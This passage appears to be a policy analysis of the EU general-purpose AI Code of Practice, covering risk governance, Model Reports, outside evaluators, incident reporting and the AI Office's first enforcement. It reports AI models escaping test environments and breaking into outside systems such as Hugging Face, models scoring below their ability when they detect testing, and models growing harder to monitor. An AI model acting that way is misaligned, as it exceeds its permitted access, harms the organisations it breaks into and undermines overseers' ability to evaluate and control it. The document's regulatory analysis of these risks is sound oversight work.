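Commitment 8 draws more on standards practice, and less on the laboratories, than any other commitment. It separates four risk-management responsibilities, as banks and insurers have long done. A committee of the board or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and internal auditors check whether the arrangement works.

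The executive who monitors the risk may not also run research or product development. Otherwise the same person could be responsible both for launching a model on time and for identifying reasons not to launch it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which builds on guidance from the American standards agency NIST, similarly recommends separate management for the people who develop a system and those who test it.

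In the invented cyber case, the head of research would own the risk and probably want to release the model. The chief risk officer's staff would run the assessment and justify the 18-point margin. Internal auditors could later compare the margin with what attackers achieved, and report to the board if the company repeatedly set it too low.

Under the Code, a company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. The presumption applies only within the Code and is much weaker than the one a harmonised standard gives under the Act. Small companies may give the oversight role to a single board member. Under Measure 8.2, the people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, which a company might check with anonymous employee surveys.

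Words such as "suitable" and "appropriate" are open to interpretation, and on 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to read them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, as a court would, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It then sets out priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

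The checklist should help a company that wants to comply, and it gives the AI Office a more concrete basis for questions. An organisation chart is easy to inspect, but it doesn't show whether the risk officer has any influence. A risk officer makes a difference only if the company has, at least once, delayed something profitable on that person's advice. Many banks had chief risk officers and audit committees before the 2008 financial crisis, and several still took risks that ruined them.

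## Reports, outside evaluators and incident duties in place of certification

An internal risk process protects the public better if someone outside the company can check it. For ordinary products, authorities rely on a technical file, sometimes a notified body's inspection, comparisons with products that have already passed, and accident reports after sale. The Code has a rough counterpart to each, but a company that follows it receives no certificate and needs no approval to release a model.

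### The Model Report and the technical file

The maker of an ordinary product writes a technical file and keeps it in case an authority asks for it. Authorities never see most of these files. Commitment 7 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a company that signs the Code to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The company may redact passages only where national security law requires it.

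In the report, the company explains in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and how large its safety margins are. It lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail, and describes how it reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. Suppose a company lets only vetted security firms use a model's hacking functions. Its case for release depends on keeping everyone else out, so it should list a way around the identity checks among those conditions. If someone finds one, the company has to update the report.

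Engineers in some dangerous industries would call this a safety case, a structured argument that an installation is safe enough to run. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require one for every offshore platform, and a platform cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. An AI company, by contrast, can release its model before anyone at the AI Office has read the Model Report.

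The company also includes in the report every test result that matters for understanding the risks, and explains how it scored each test and drew out the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, it adds at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs, so that the AI Office can compare the score with the model's actual behaviour.

Five samples are too few to check a test thoroughly. Suppose a software bug spoils 10 percent of the runs in a test, making the model look less capable than it is. Five random samples would have a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including at least one spoiled run, and thirty would have a 96 percent chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must also send any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

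Some of the required content concerns future development, which a lift maker's technical file does not cover. The company must describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and report changes that could make existing safeguards less useful, such as written reasoning that becomes harder for people to follow.

The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days, about three weeks, if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the wider risks, but it can send the test results later. The AI Office might therefore have the argument for releasing a model without most of the evidence for three weeks, while the public is already using it.

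Later events such as a serious incident or a much better test method can also force an update. If the company changes the model in a way that undermines the reasoning in its report, it must finish a new assessment before it releases the change. For its most capable models, the company also sends an updated report every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model is as safe as an earlier one for every identified risk. By contrast, under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, only a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, so a better test method does not trigger one.

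Commitment 10 adds documentation closer to a traditional technical file. The company keeps detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years and shows them to the AI Office on request. It publishes a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

The AI Office therefore learns more about a model, and sooner, than a market surveillance authority normally learns about a toy. But it has no official pass mark to judge the report against, because the company sets its own risk tiers. The Office also needs staff to read the reports. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff,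 over 40 of them in its safety unit. If ten companies each had two models at the top of their range, the six-monthly updates alone would produce 40 reports a year, each backed by hundreds of pages of tests.

### Outside evaluators and notified bodies

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent outside evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. This is stricter than what the Act requires for most high-risk systems. A company selling a CV-screening tool, for example, does not have to let an outsider examine it before sale.

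A company is exempt from using outside evaluators for a risk if its model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, for instance with a wider safety margin.

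Under product law, by contrast, a manufacturer that needs a notified body and cannot find one cannot sell the product. Enough medical device manufacturers had this problem that the EU extended the transition to its new rules in 2023, partly because there were too few notified bodies to handle the work. The Code avoids this bottleneck by letting a company proceed when no evaluator is available, but a company in a hurry may then have less reason to look for one.

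An evaluator must know the field of risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. It must be independent of the company in its finances, operations and management. The company must give the evaluator adequate access to the model, which may include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. It must also provide relevant documents, computing power and engineering help. The company may not store or analyse the test inputs and outputs without permission, so that it cannot train its next model on the test questions.

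The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but METR had ten with Claude Mythos 5.1. "Adequate" access is also open to interpretation, since few evaluators will need every item on the list. These requirements already serve as a reference beyond the signatories. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares them with the external testing of models from eight companies, three of them Chinese.

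The Code does not specify who pays the evaluators. The company appoints them and supplies the resources, so it will normally pay most of the cost, as a manufacturer pays its notified body. That makes the ban on financial dependence difficult to apply. An evaluator that earns €1.5 million of its €2 million income from one laboratory could hardly afford to lose that client, but the Code does not specify what share of income counts as dependence. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), a US government report, cites commenters who warned that companies can capture the auditors they hire.

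A notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate that the law requires. An evaluator under the Code can't block a release, because the company alone makes that decision. But the company must attach any available report by the evaluator to the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether and how the evaluator's input affected the decision. If an evaluator warns that a model can plan a cyberattack and the company releases it anyway, the AI Office should be able to see both the warning and the decision to release.

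A private certifier that can refuse approval may still inspect poorly, because it depends on what the manufacturer shows it and on fees from the companies it checks. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

Evaluators also have a role after release that notified bodies lack. Under Measure 3.5, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, again including a version with few safeguards. Evaluators depend on the company for that version because it is not sold, whereas a consumer group can buy a toy and test it. The company must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. It normally cannot delay publication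 of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Scoring the evaluators

National authorities designate notified bodies and can withdraw the designation. The EU has no such system for model evaluators, so the AI Office has begun to define what makes a good evaluator. In March 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the Commission might use its network of experts to draw up a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers.

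The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. It presented this proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Participants mostly welcomed the idea but raised some concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring method and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office may still change its views as the field develops.

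A score could make the rule on independence easier to enforce. A company could still hire a weak evaluator, but the AI Office could then conclude that the company had failed to use a qualified one. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued in June 2026, sought people with experience in evaluating models or a record of influential papers. Some of the organisations that advised on the scores will therefore presumably receive one, which is awkward. With so few experts available, the AI Office could hardly have avoided this, though it could publish the criteria for others to criticise.

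The workshop left out the experts whom the Commission may appoint. *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, as reproduced by Springlex, says the Commission can have independent experts evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts answer to the regulator, not to the company, so they are closer to public inspectors than anyone else in the system. But the Act does not require such an evaluation before every release.

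### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who arrives a month before release sees a nearly finished model and may learn little about earlier versions or how the company uses its models internally. The AI Office is now looking at embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators have access like that of employees for an extended period. They can examine internal models and documents and talk to staff.

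The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on outside evaluators. Many basic rules are still undecided. The AI Office asks who could grade the evaluators, whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, and how long they should stay. It also asks when a company may redact or delay their findings, and whether a report should disclose when missing passages affect its conclusions.

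Embedded evaluators could find problems that a test of the final product would miss. They might notice that staff had dropped an inconvenient test, or read an incident log that nobody had thought to send them. But people who share an office with a team for a year may start to share its assumptions, and confidentiality agreements could prevent them from telling anyone what they saw. The AI Office has therefore raised the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing a cooling-off period. The American nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants and also rotates them after some years, but those inspectors are government employees, and the regulator can order a shutdown.

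In an informal discussion paper in October 2026, Hungary proposed giving a similar power over AI development to a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU specialists. According to Bede's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), these experts could join companies' work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop a model's development if necessary. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, repeated the idea in Brussels on 1 December. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made similar proposals for involving independent outsiders, but argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough.

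The Hungarian plan would deal with danger before a model reaches the market, which both CE marking and the Code's evaluators handle poorly. But most of the leading developers train their models in the United States, outside the EU's jurisdiction, so the EU could not simply send inspectors there and order a training run to stop. It could make inspectors' access a condition of selling in Europe, but this would require new legislation, and a company might then release its best models elsewhere first.

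### Similarly safe models and equivalent products

Product makers don't always have to prove everything again for a new version. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can often bring it to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Code likewise lets a company skip outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". METR's sample Framework includes a section on such models.

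A reference model must have passed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also qualify without an assessment under the Code. In either case, the company must know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 then sets three tests for the new model. First, the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor gain in ability that does not materially increase the risk. Third, the company must know of no other difference, such as one in design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

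Suppose a company releases a large model in March after a full assessment, and in September wants to sell a smaller version that costs a tenth as much to run. The large model scored 41 and 56 percent on two tests of biological knowledge, and the small one scores 35 and 52 percent. Both have the same filters. The small model gives an amateur no new way to obtain a weapon, and its lower price matters little because the amateur could already afford to ask the large model. The company can reasonably treat the small model as similarly safe for biological risk.

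Cyber risk is less straightforward. On one set of 200 hacking tasks, the large model solved 72 percent and the small one solved 73 percent. Chance could easily explain the difference. If the two results are statistically independent, the small model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points below the large model's to 10 points above it. The Code requires a sufficient safety margin for measurement error, so a careful company would run more tasks. With 2,000 tasks and the same one-point gap, the range would narrow to about 2 points below to 4 points above.

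The lower price may also increase the danger. Suppose the large model succeeds at a difficult break-in on 5 percent of attempts and the small one on 4 percent. A budget that buys ten attempts with the large model buys a hundred with the small one. If each attempt is independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 40 percent with the large model and 98 percent with the small one. The small model would then fail the third test even though it is slightly worse at the task. The company would need outside evaluators for cyber risk but not for biological risk.

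This exemption saves scarce evaluators from repeating work on models that add little danger. It also relieves the company of some duties after release, including giving outside researchers free access to study that risk. But the public loses an independent check in cases where the company believes nothing has changed. Light-weight benchmarks may not reveal a new ability, and a model that detects that it is being tested may score below its actual ability.

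Equivalence has a poor record when makers base each comparison on an earlier one. DePuy's ASR hip implant reached American patients through a chain of comparisons with earlier devices, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many implants failed early. The Code seems to prevent such chains, since a reference model must have completed the full assessment process. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, however, the company has up to six months to find another or complete the assessment the newer model skipped. The newer model may stay on sale during that time, unless the company has grounds to consider that model's risks unacceptable.

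### Incident reports and product vigilance

Makers of medical devices must tell the authorities when a device has seriously hurt someone, a duty known as vigilance. EU law gives them 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. Commitment 9 of the Code uses the same periods and adds a five-day period for cybersecurity. The Act has similar deadlines for high-risk AI systems.

| Harm | Initial report under the Code | Deadline for high-risk systems |
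|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

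The Code's two-day deadline covers disruption only if it is both serious and irreversible, although ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions only the first condition. A blackout that engineers repair the same afternoon might not qualify, but the five-day limit would probably apply if a cyberattack caused it.

The reporting period starts when the company first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. If a company learns on 1 March that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network, it must send an initial report by 6 March with the dates, the harm, the chain of events and its response so far. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the matter on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July and must explain the root cause, including what the attackers asked the model and how they got around its safeguards.

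The cause of an incident is often easier to find with a physical product than with an AI model. A hospital can return a faulty insulin pump to its maker with the fault still in it. An AI company may first learn of an attack from a newspaper, and if the criminals ran a downloaded copy of the model, the company will have no record of what they asked it. The Code therefore requires companies to search police reports, media reports, incident databases and similar sources, and to give customers and other outsiders a way to report incidents. A company that searches carelessly will still find fewer incidents to report.

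The Code covers misuse more fully than ordinary vigilance, which deals mainly with devices that fail or have misleading instructions. If a model helps a burglar disable an alarm, the company may have to report the harm even if the model worked perfectly. But corrective action is weaker for open models, because a developer cannot retrieve parameters that strangers have copied. A pump maker can trace the pumps it has sold and ask hospitals to return them.

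The Code covers near misses less thoroughly than serious incidents. A company must include patterns of near misses in a report if they are connected to a serious incident, and a near miss may also require the company to update its Model Report. But the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. In aviation, EU law requires pilots and others to report many dangerous occurrences within 72 hours, even when nobody is hurt. The same approach would suit loss of control, because regulators could learn from a near escape before a model actually escapes.

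### Should outside certification be mandatory?

The case for certification begins with companies' conflict of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in a talk that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). The Code brings in outside evaluators, but a company can release a model over their objections. Under certification, it would have to deal with those objections before earning anything from the model.

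A mandatory certificate would also bind companies that have not signed the Code. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, but a recital of the Act refers to "internal or independent external testing", so they could argue that their own tests are enough. A signatory that gives outside evaluators a month may therefore lose time to a competitor that does not. A mandatory certificate would remove that advantage. The EU already requires an official type certificate for passenger aircraft designs before airlines can fly them commercially.

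Opponents answer that an aircraft inspector has a standard to check against. Model evaluators are still working out what good practice is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the United States and Japan, set out guidance for third-party evaluators only in July 2026, in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents that guidance alongside unresolved questions about measuring AI. A certifier deciding today whether a model was safe would need to choose the tests and invent the pass mark.

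A premature certificate could lead customers to trust a model more than the evidence justified, and after an accident the company could cite the certificate in its defence. There may also be too few qualified evaluators, a shortage that commenters already saw in 2024, according to NTIA. If a handful of private certifiers could block every major release, AI companies would have strong reasons to choose the most lenient one.

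This is a good argument against certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one against making outside examination mandatory. Even without an agreed danger threshold, an inspector can confirm that a company ran the tests it reports, that evaluators had the promised access, and that the safeguards required by the company's own Framework exist. The EU could require a signed statement on these points before release and leave any decision to block the model to the AI Office, which does not depend on the company for fees. This should add little delay for companies that follow the Code, since they should already be giving most evaluators at least 20 business days.

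## The Code in use and the first enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not compel answers or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. By then most of the leading developers had signed the Code. That summer, two of them disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

### Who signed and who refused

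On 1 August 2025, Euronews reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 and did not explain the drop. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others are smaller firms, such as Pleias and Linagora in France, which probably have no model in the stricter tier, so the safety chapter does not affect them and signing mostly concerns transparency and copyright.

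Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach. It must still comply with the Act's copyright and transparency rules, and show that it does by means other than the Code.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. Google had similar concerns about trade secrets and slower approvals but signed. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed either, although anyone in Europe can download many of their models.

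Refusing to sign the Code does not release a company from Articles 53 and 55. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that has not signed compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, similarly interprets the Office's requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to mean that it expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

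If Mätzler is right, the Code has become the benchmark even for Meta. The Act allows more freedom, because "alternative adequate means" could include measures that look nothing like the Code's. If a company never let outsiders test its models but could show mathematically that a safeguard holds, the AI Office would have to judge whether the safeguard is adequate and could not fault the company merely for lacking an outside evaluator. In practice, a company that departs from the Code will have more to explain.

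Signatories also have a say in how the Code develops. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. Signing may therefore give a company that objects to a measure's wording more influence over how the measure is interpreted.

### The powers that began in August 2026

Before August 2026 the AI Office depended on voluntary cooperation. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said compliance with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory that month. Four articles of the Act contain the main enforcement powers.

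| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance, or the scientific panel has asked for them |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request corrective measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is necessary and appropriate |
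| 101 | Fine a provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

A request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it sends such a request, asks for access to a model or asks for corrective measures.

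Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts after consulting the AI Board. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August, reproduced in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out the details. The Commission can demand the model's parameters, its source code and any access that the company's own employees have. It can also inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with the model.

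This last power appears to let the Commission's experts suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Apollo Research proposes. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the experts do, so that the test questions stay secret.

Finding the experts may be harder. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contract they have had with an AI provider in at least the previous twelve months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. This is sensible, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models have usually worked with the companies that make them. The provider concerned can also object to a particular expert.

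Article 93 of the AI Act sets out what the European Commission can do if a test reveals a serious problem. The Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the text does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can demand better safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such precondition. Read literally, the Act makes it easier to take a model off the market than to require better safeguards, though a court would probably insist that the Commission try the milder step first.

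The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the case. Competition authorities often end cases this way. A developer might promise, for example, to run every cybersecurity test on a network with no route to the internet. If it later broke the promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm. The Commission can then keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding. No other power comes as close to stopping a release in advance. But a company that follows the Code can wait until the day of release to send its Model Report, so the AI Office will often lack the evidence for such an order. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a company subject to them might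 challenge the regulation in court.

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €40 billion, the limit is €1.2 billion.

Whether the fine is enough to deter a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rules. Suppose a thorough assessment would delay a model by three weeks, and each week of delay costs the company €100 million. If it sees a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, skipping the assessment saves €300 million at an expected cost of €120 million. A company that considered only these sums would skip it. The power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent, since it could cost the company all its European income from that model.

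A company accused of a breach has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the Commission's file. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct.

The AI Office also has new sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool that employees of AI companies can use to report possible violations securely, and a separate channel for firms that build on other companies' models. The small firm with the CV-screening tool could use that channel if its supplier refused to provide the documentation it needs. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office.

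### The requests of 24 August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", three weeks after it gained its powers. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer, and the authority can follow up with a decision that compels a reply. The AI Act separates voluntary from compulsory requests less clearly, because Article 91 obliges the company to answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* nevertheless describes a similar two-step procedure, in which a company that does not reply receives a second request from the Commission and then risks a fine.

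Companies with models in the stricter tier had to answer additional questions on Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

These subjects closely match commitments in the Code. A signatory that had prepared its Framework and Model Reports properly should have had most of the answers on file. A company outside the Code would have had to collect them, which gives some support to the Commission's claim that signing reduces paperwork.

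The Commission sent a separate set of requests, on copyright, to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data and others that had ignored informal questions. It thus started with a duty that it can easily check by looking for the summary on a company's website.

Virkkunen would not name the companies that received the safety questions. She said only that they developed some of the most advanced models, and that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them for months. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the AI Office is treating Meta more strictly than the signatories, as its published policy suggests it would.

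### Models that broke out of their tests

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the AI Act. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, which the company later traced to a single testing partner.

The Commission sharpened its tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" these providers got their house in order and added that, in extreme cases, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

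*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the Office judged insufficient. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the Commission had demanded information from both by 9 October. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting the same day to discuss loss-of-control incidents and how well people can still monitor models.

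The Commission asked more questions in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which cites a report by Maximilian Henning. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These incidents tested several parts of the Code. The most obvious failure was in isolating a company's own models, which the Code requires. In Anthropic's case, an outside partner had set up the tests, but the Code makes the developer responsible for isolation, so the developer presumably has to check its partner's network settings too.

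The reporting deadlines have a gap because the five-day period for a serious cybersecurity breach starts only when the company knows of or suspects the breach. For Anthropic's January incident, even if it was serious enough to report, the period would have started seven months after the break-in. If a company never reads its test records, the period may never start. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents, but mostly in outside sources. Requiring companies to search the logs of dangerous tests within a few weeks would close much of this gap.

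Whether the Act applies to the incidents at all is less certain. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this doubt, and lawyers cited by Constantin believe the research exemption in Article 2 excludes testing from the Act.

The Commission can base an argument on the text of Article 55, which requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

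A judge might reconcile the two articles by asking whether the model was already on the market. The exemption covers only what happens before then, so a company could not easily rely on it if a released model broke out during a test. The company would have a stronger case if the model was unreleased, like the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January incident. That result would be rather perverse, since developers test unreleased models precisely because they know less about them.

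The companies could also argue that a fine would be retroactive, because the break-ins happened before 2 August 2026. The duties already applied then, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the weaknesses continued after that date, or if a company gave misleading answers to its questions, which is a breach in itself.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc reports, again citing Bloomberg, that the Commission could do so in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing both companies' replies. If it finds the replies insufficient, it can use Article 92 to evaluate the models without first deciding whether anyone has broken the law.

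### How good the Frameworks are

The incidents showed failures of practice at two companies, but they reveal little about the quality of written Frameworks across the industry. Researchers have compared these Frameworks with the Code and with the methods of older safety-critical industries.

In April 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues published *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. They searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety policies and model cards, for passages matching the sixteen safety commitments in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Their study undermines the complaint that the drafters invented duties new to the industry.

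CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that July that the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices", which seems to contradict Stelling and colleagues. Both can be right, because an idea can be common in the industry while few companies carry it out to the standard the Code requires. Stelling and colleagues counted a measure as having a precedent if companies had written something relevant about it, and they warned that this was no test of legal compliance. A company might write that it "works with external experts" because one consultant spent a week with a model. The Code would require it to choose qualified evaluators for each systemic risk and give them adequate access and time.

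In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, SaferAI used the second benchmark to score the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 percent. So the leaders could improve a good deal by copying their competitors, but nearly half of what SaferAI looks for appeared in none of the twelve documents. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks.

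SaferAI scores companies against its own criteria, so a score of 35 percent does not mean that a company meets a third of the Code. A signatory that describes its risks in words could comply fully with the Code and still lose points for not giving a number. The criteria and the Code are closer on unknown risks, because the Code requires open-ended testing. SaferAI chose criteria that match its own view of good risk management, although decades of engineering practice support that view.

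The scores also reflect only public documents, and they are now a year old. A company may do more or less than it publishes. The AI Office receives unredacted Frameworks from signatories and could repeat the exercise with much better material. It would not have to publish the individual results. Even an average for each criterion would show companies and the public where the whole industry is weak.

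Model Reports are even harder for outsiders to judge. CSET criticises the chapter for requiring companies to publish so little of them. Most of what the public knows comes from system cards, which developers write in their own format. Google has published a safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company's own account of its compliance helps show what it believes it has promised, but is weak evidence that it has done what it promised.

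### Rival verdicts on the Code

CSET argues that the Code is a workable hybrid of law and industry practice. Before the Code, almost no companies had defined acceptable risk, and fewer than half of those in one review reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Code requires signatories to show a regulator how they define acceptable risk and test for such dangers. CSET also expects the Code to have effects outside Europe, because training a frontier model costs too much for a company to build a separate one for the EU.

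CSET praises the Code for making companies define their acceptance criteria in advance, so that they cannot relax them before a release, but the drafters dropped the word "pre-defined" from the final text. The argument about global effects also holds better for safeguards inside a model than for those around it, because a company can easily apply stricter identity checks in Europe than elsewhere, or launch there a few months later.

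The first months of enforcement partly support the favourable view. The AI Office was able to ask specific questions almost immediately because the Code had already spelled out what theft protection and outside evaluation involve. It would have had much less to ask about under Article 55 alone. JTC 21, by contrast, had completed one standard for high-risk systems by then.

Critics answer that the Office still relies mostly on what companies choose to tell it. In November 2026, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' "self-declarations" and that the EU should be able to verify what providers declare, for instance about training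 compute and evaluation results.

For example, a developer could stay below the threshold for the stricter tier by reporting slightly less compute than it used. The AI Office can demand the records, but its staff must know which ones to ask for and whether a training run is missing from them, and its safety unit is small for this work. The Commission already has the legal powers but needs people who can use them, so the letter's case for more capacity is stronger than its case for tougher action.

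The signatories also state that AI systems attacked European IT systems. When they wrote this, the Commission was still asking where the EU had been affected, so they may know of cases that it has not confirmed. The point has some legal weight because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", and a break-in at a European organisation would make a risk at that level easier to prove.

Martino Lena has a different concern, that companies present value judgements as technical findings, and more inspectors would not resolve it. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and relied mainly on the model's good behaviour as the safeguard. It added that it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Better measurement could show how much oversight had been lost, but somebody would still have to decide how much loss is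 too much, and at present OpenAI makes that decision.

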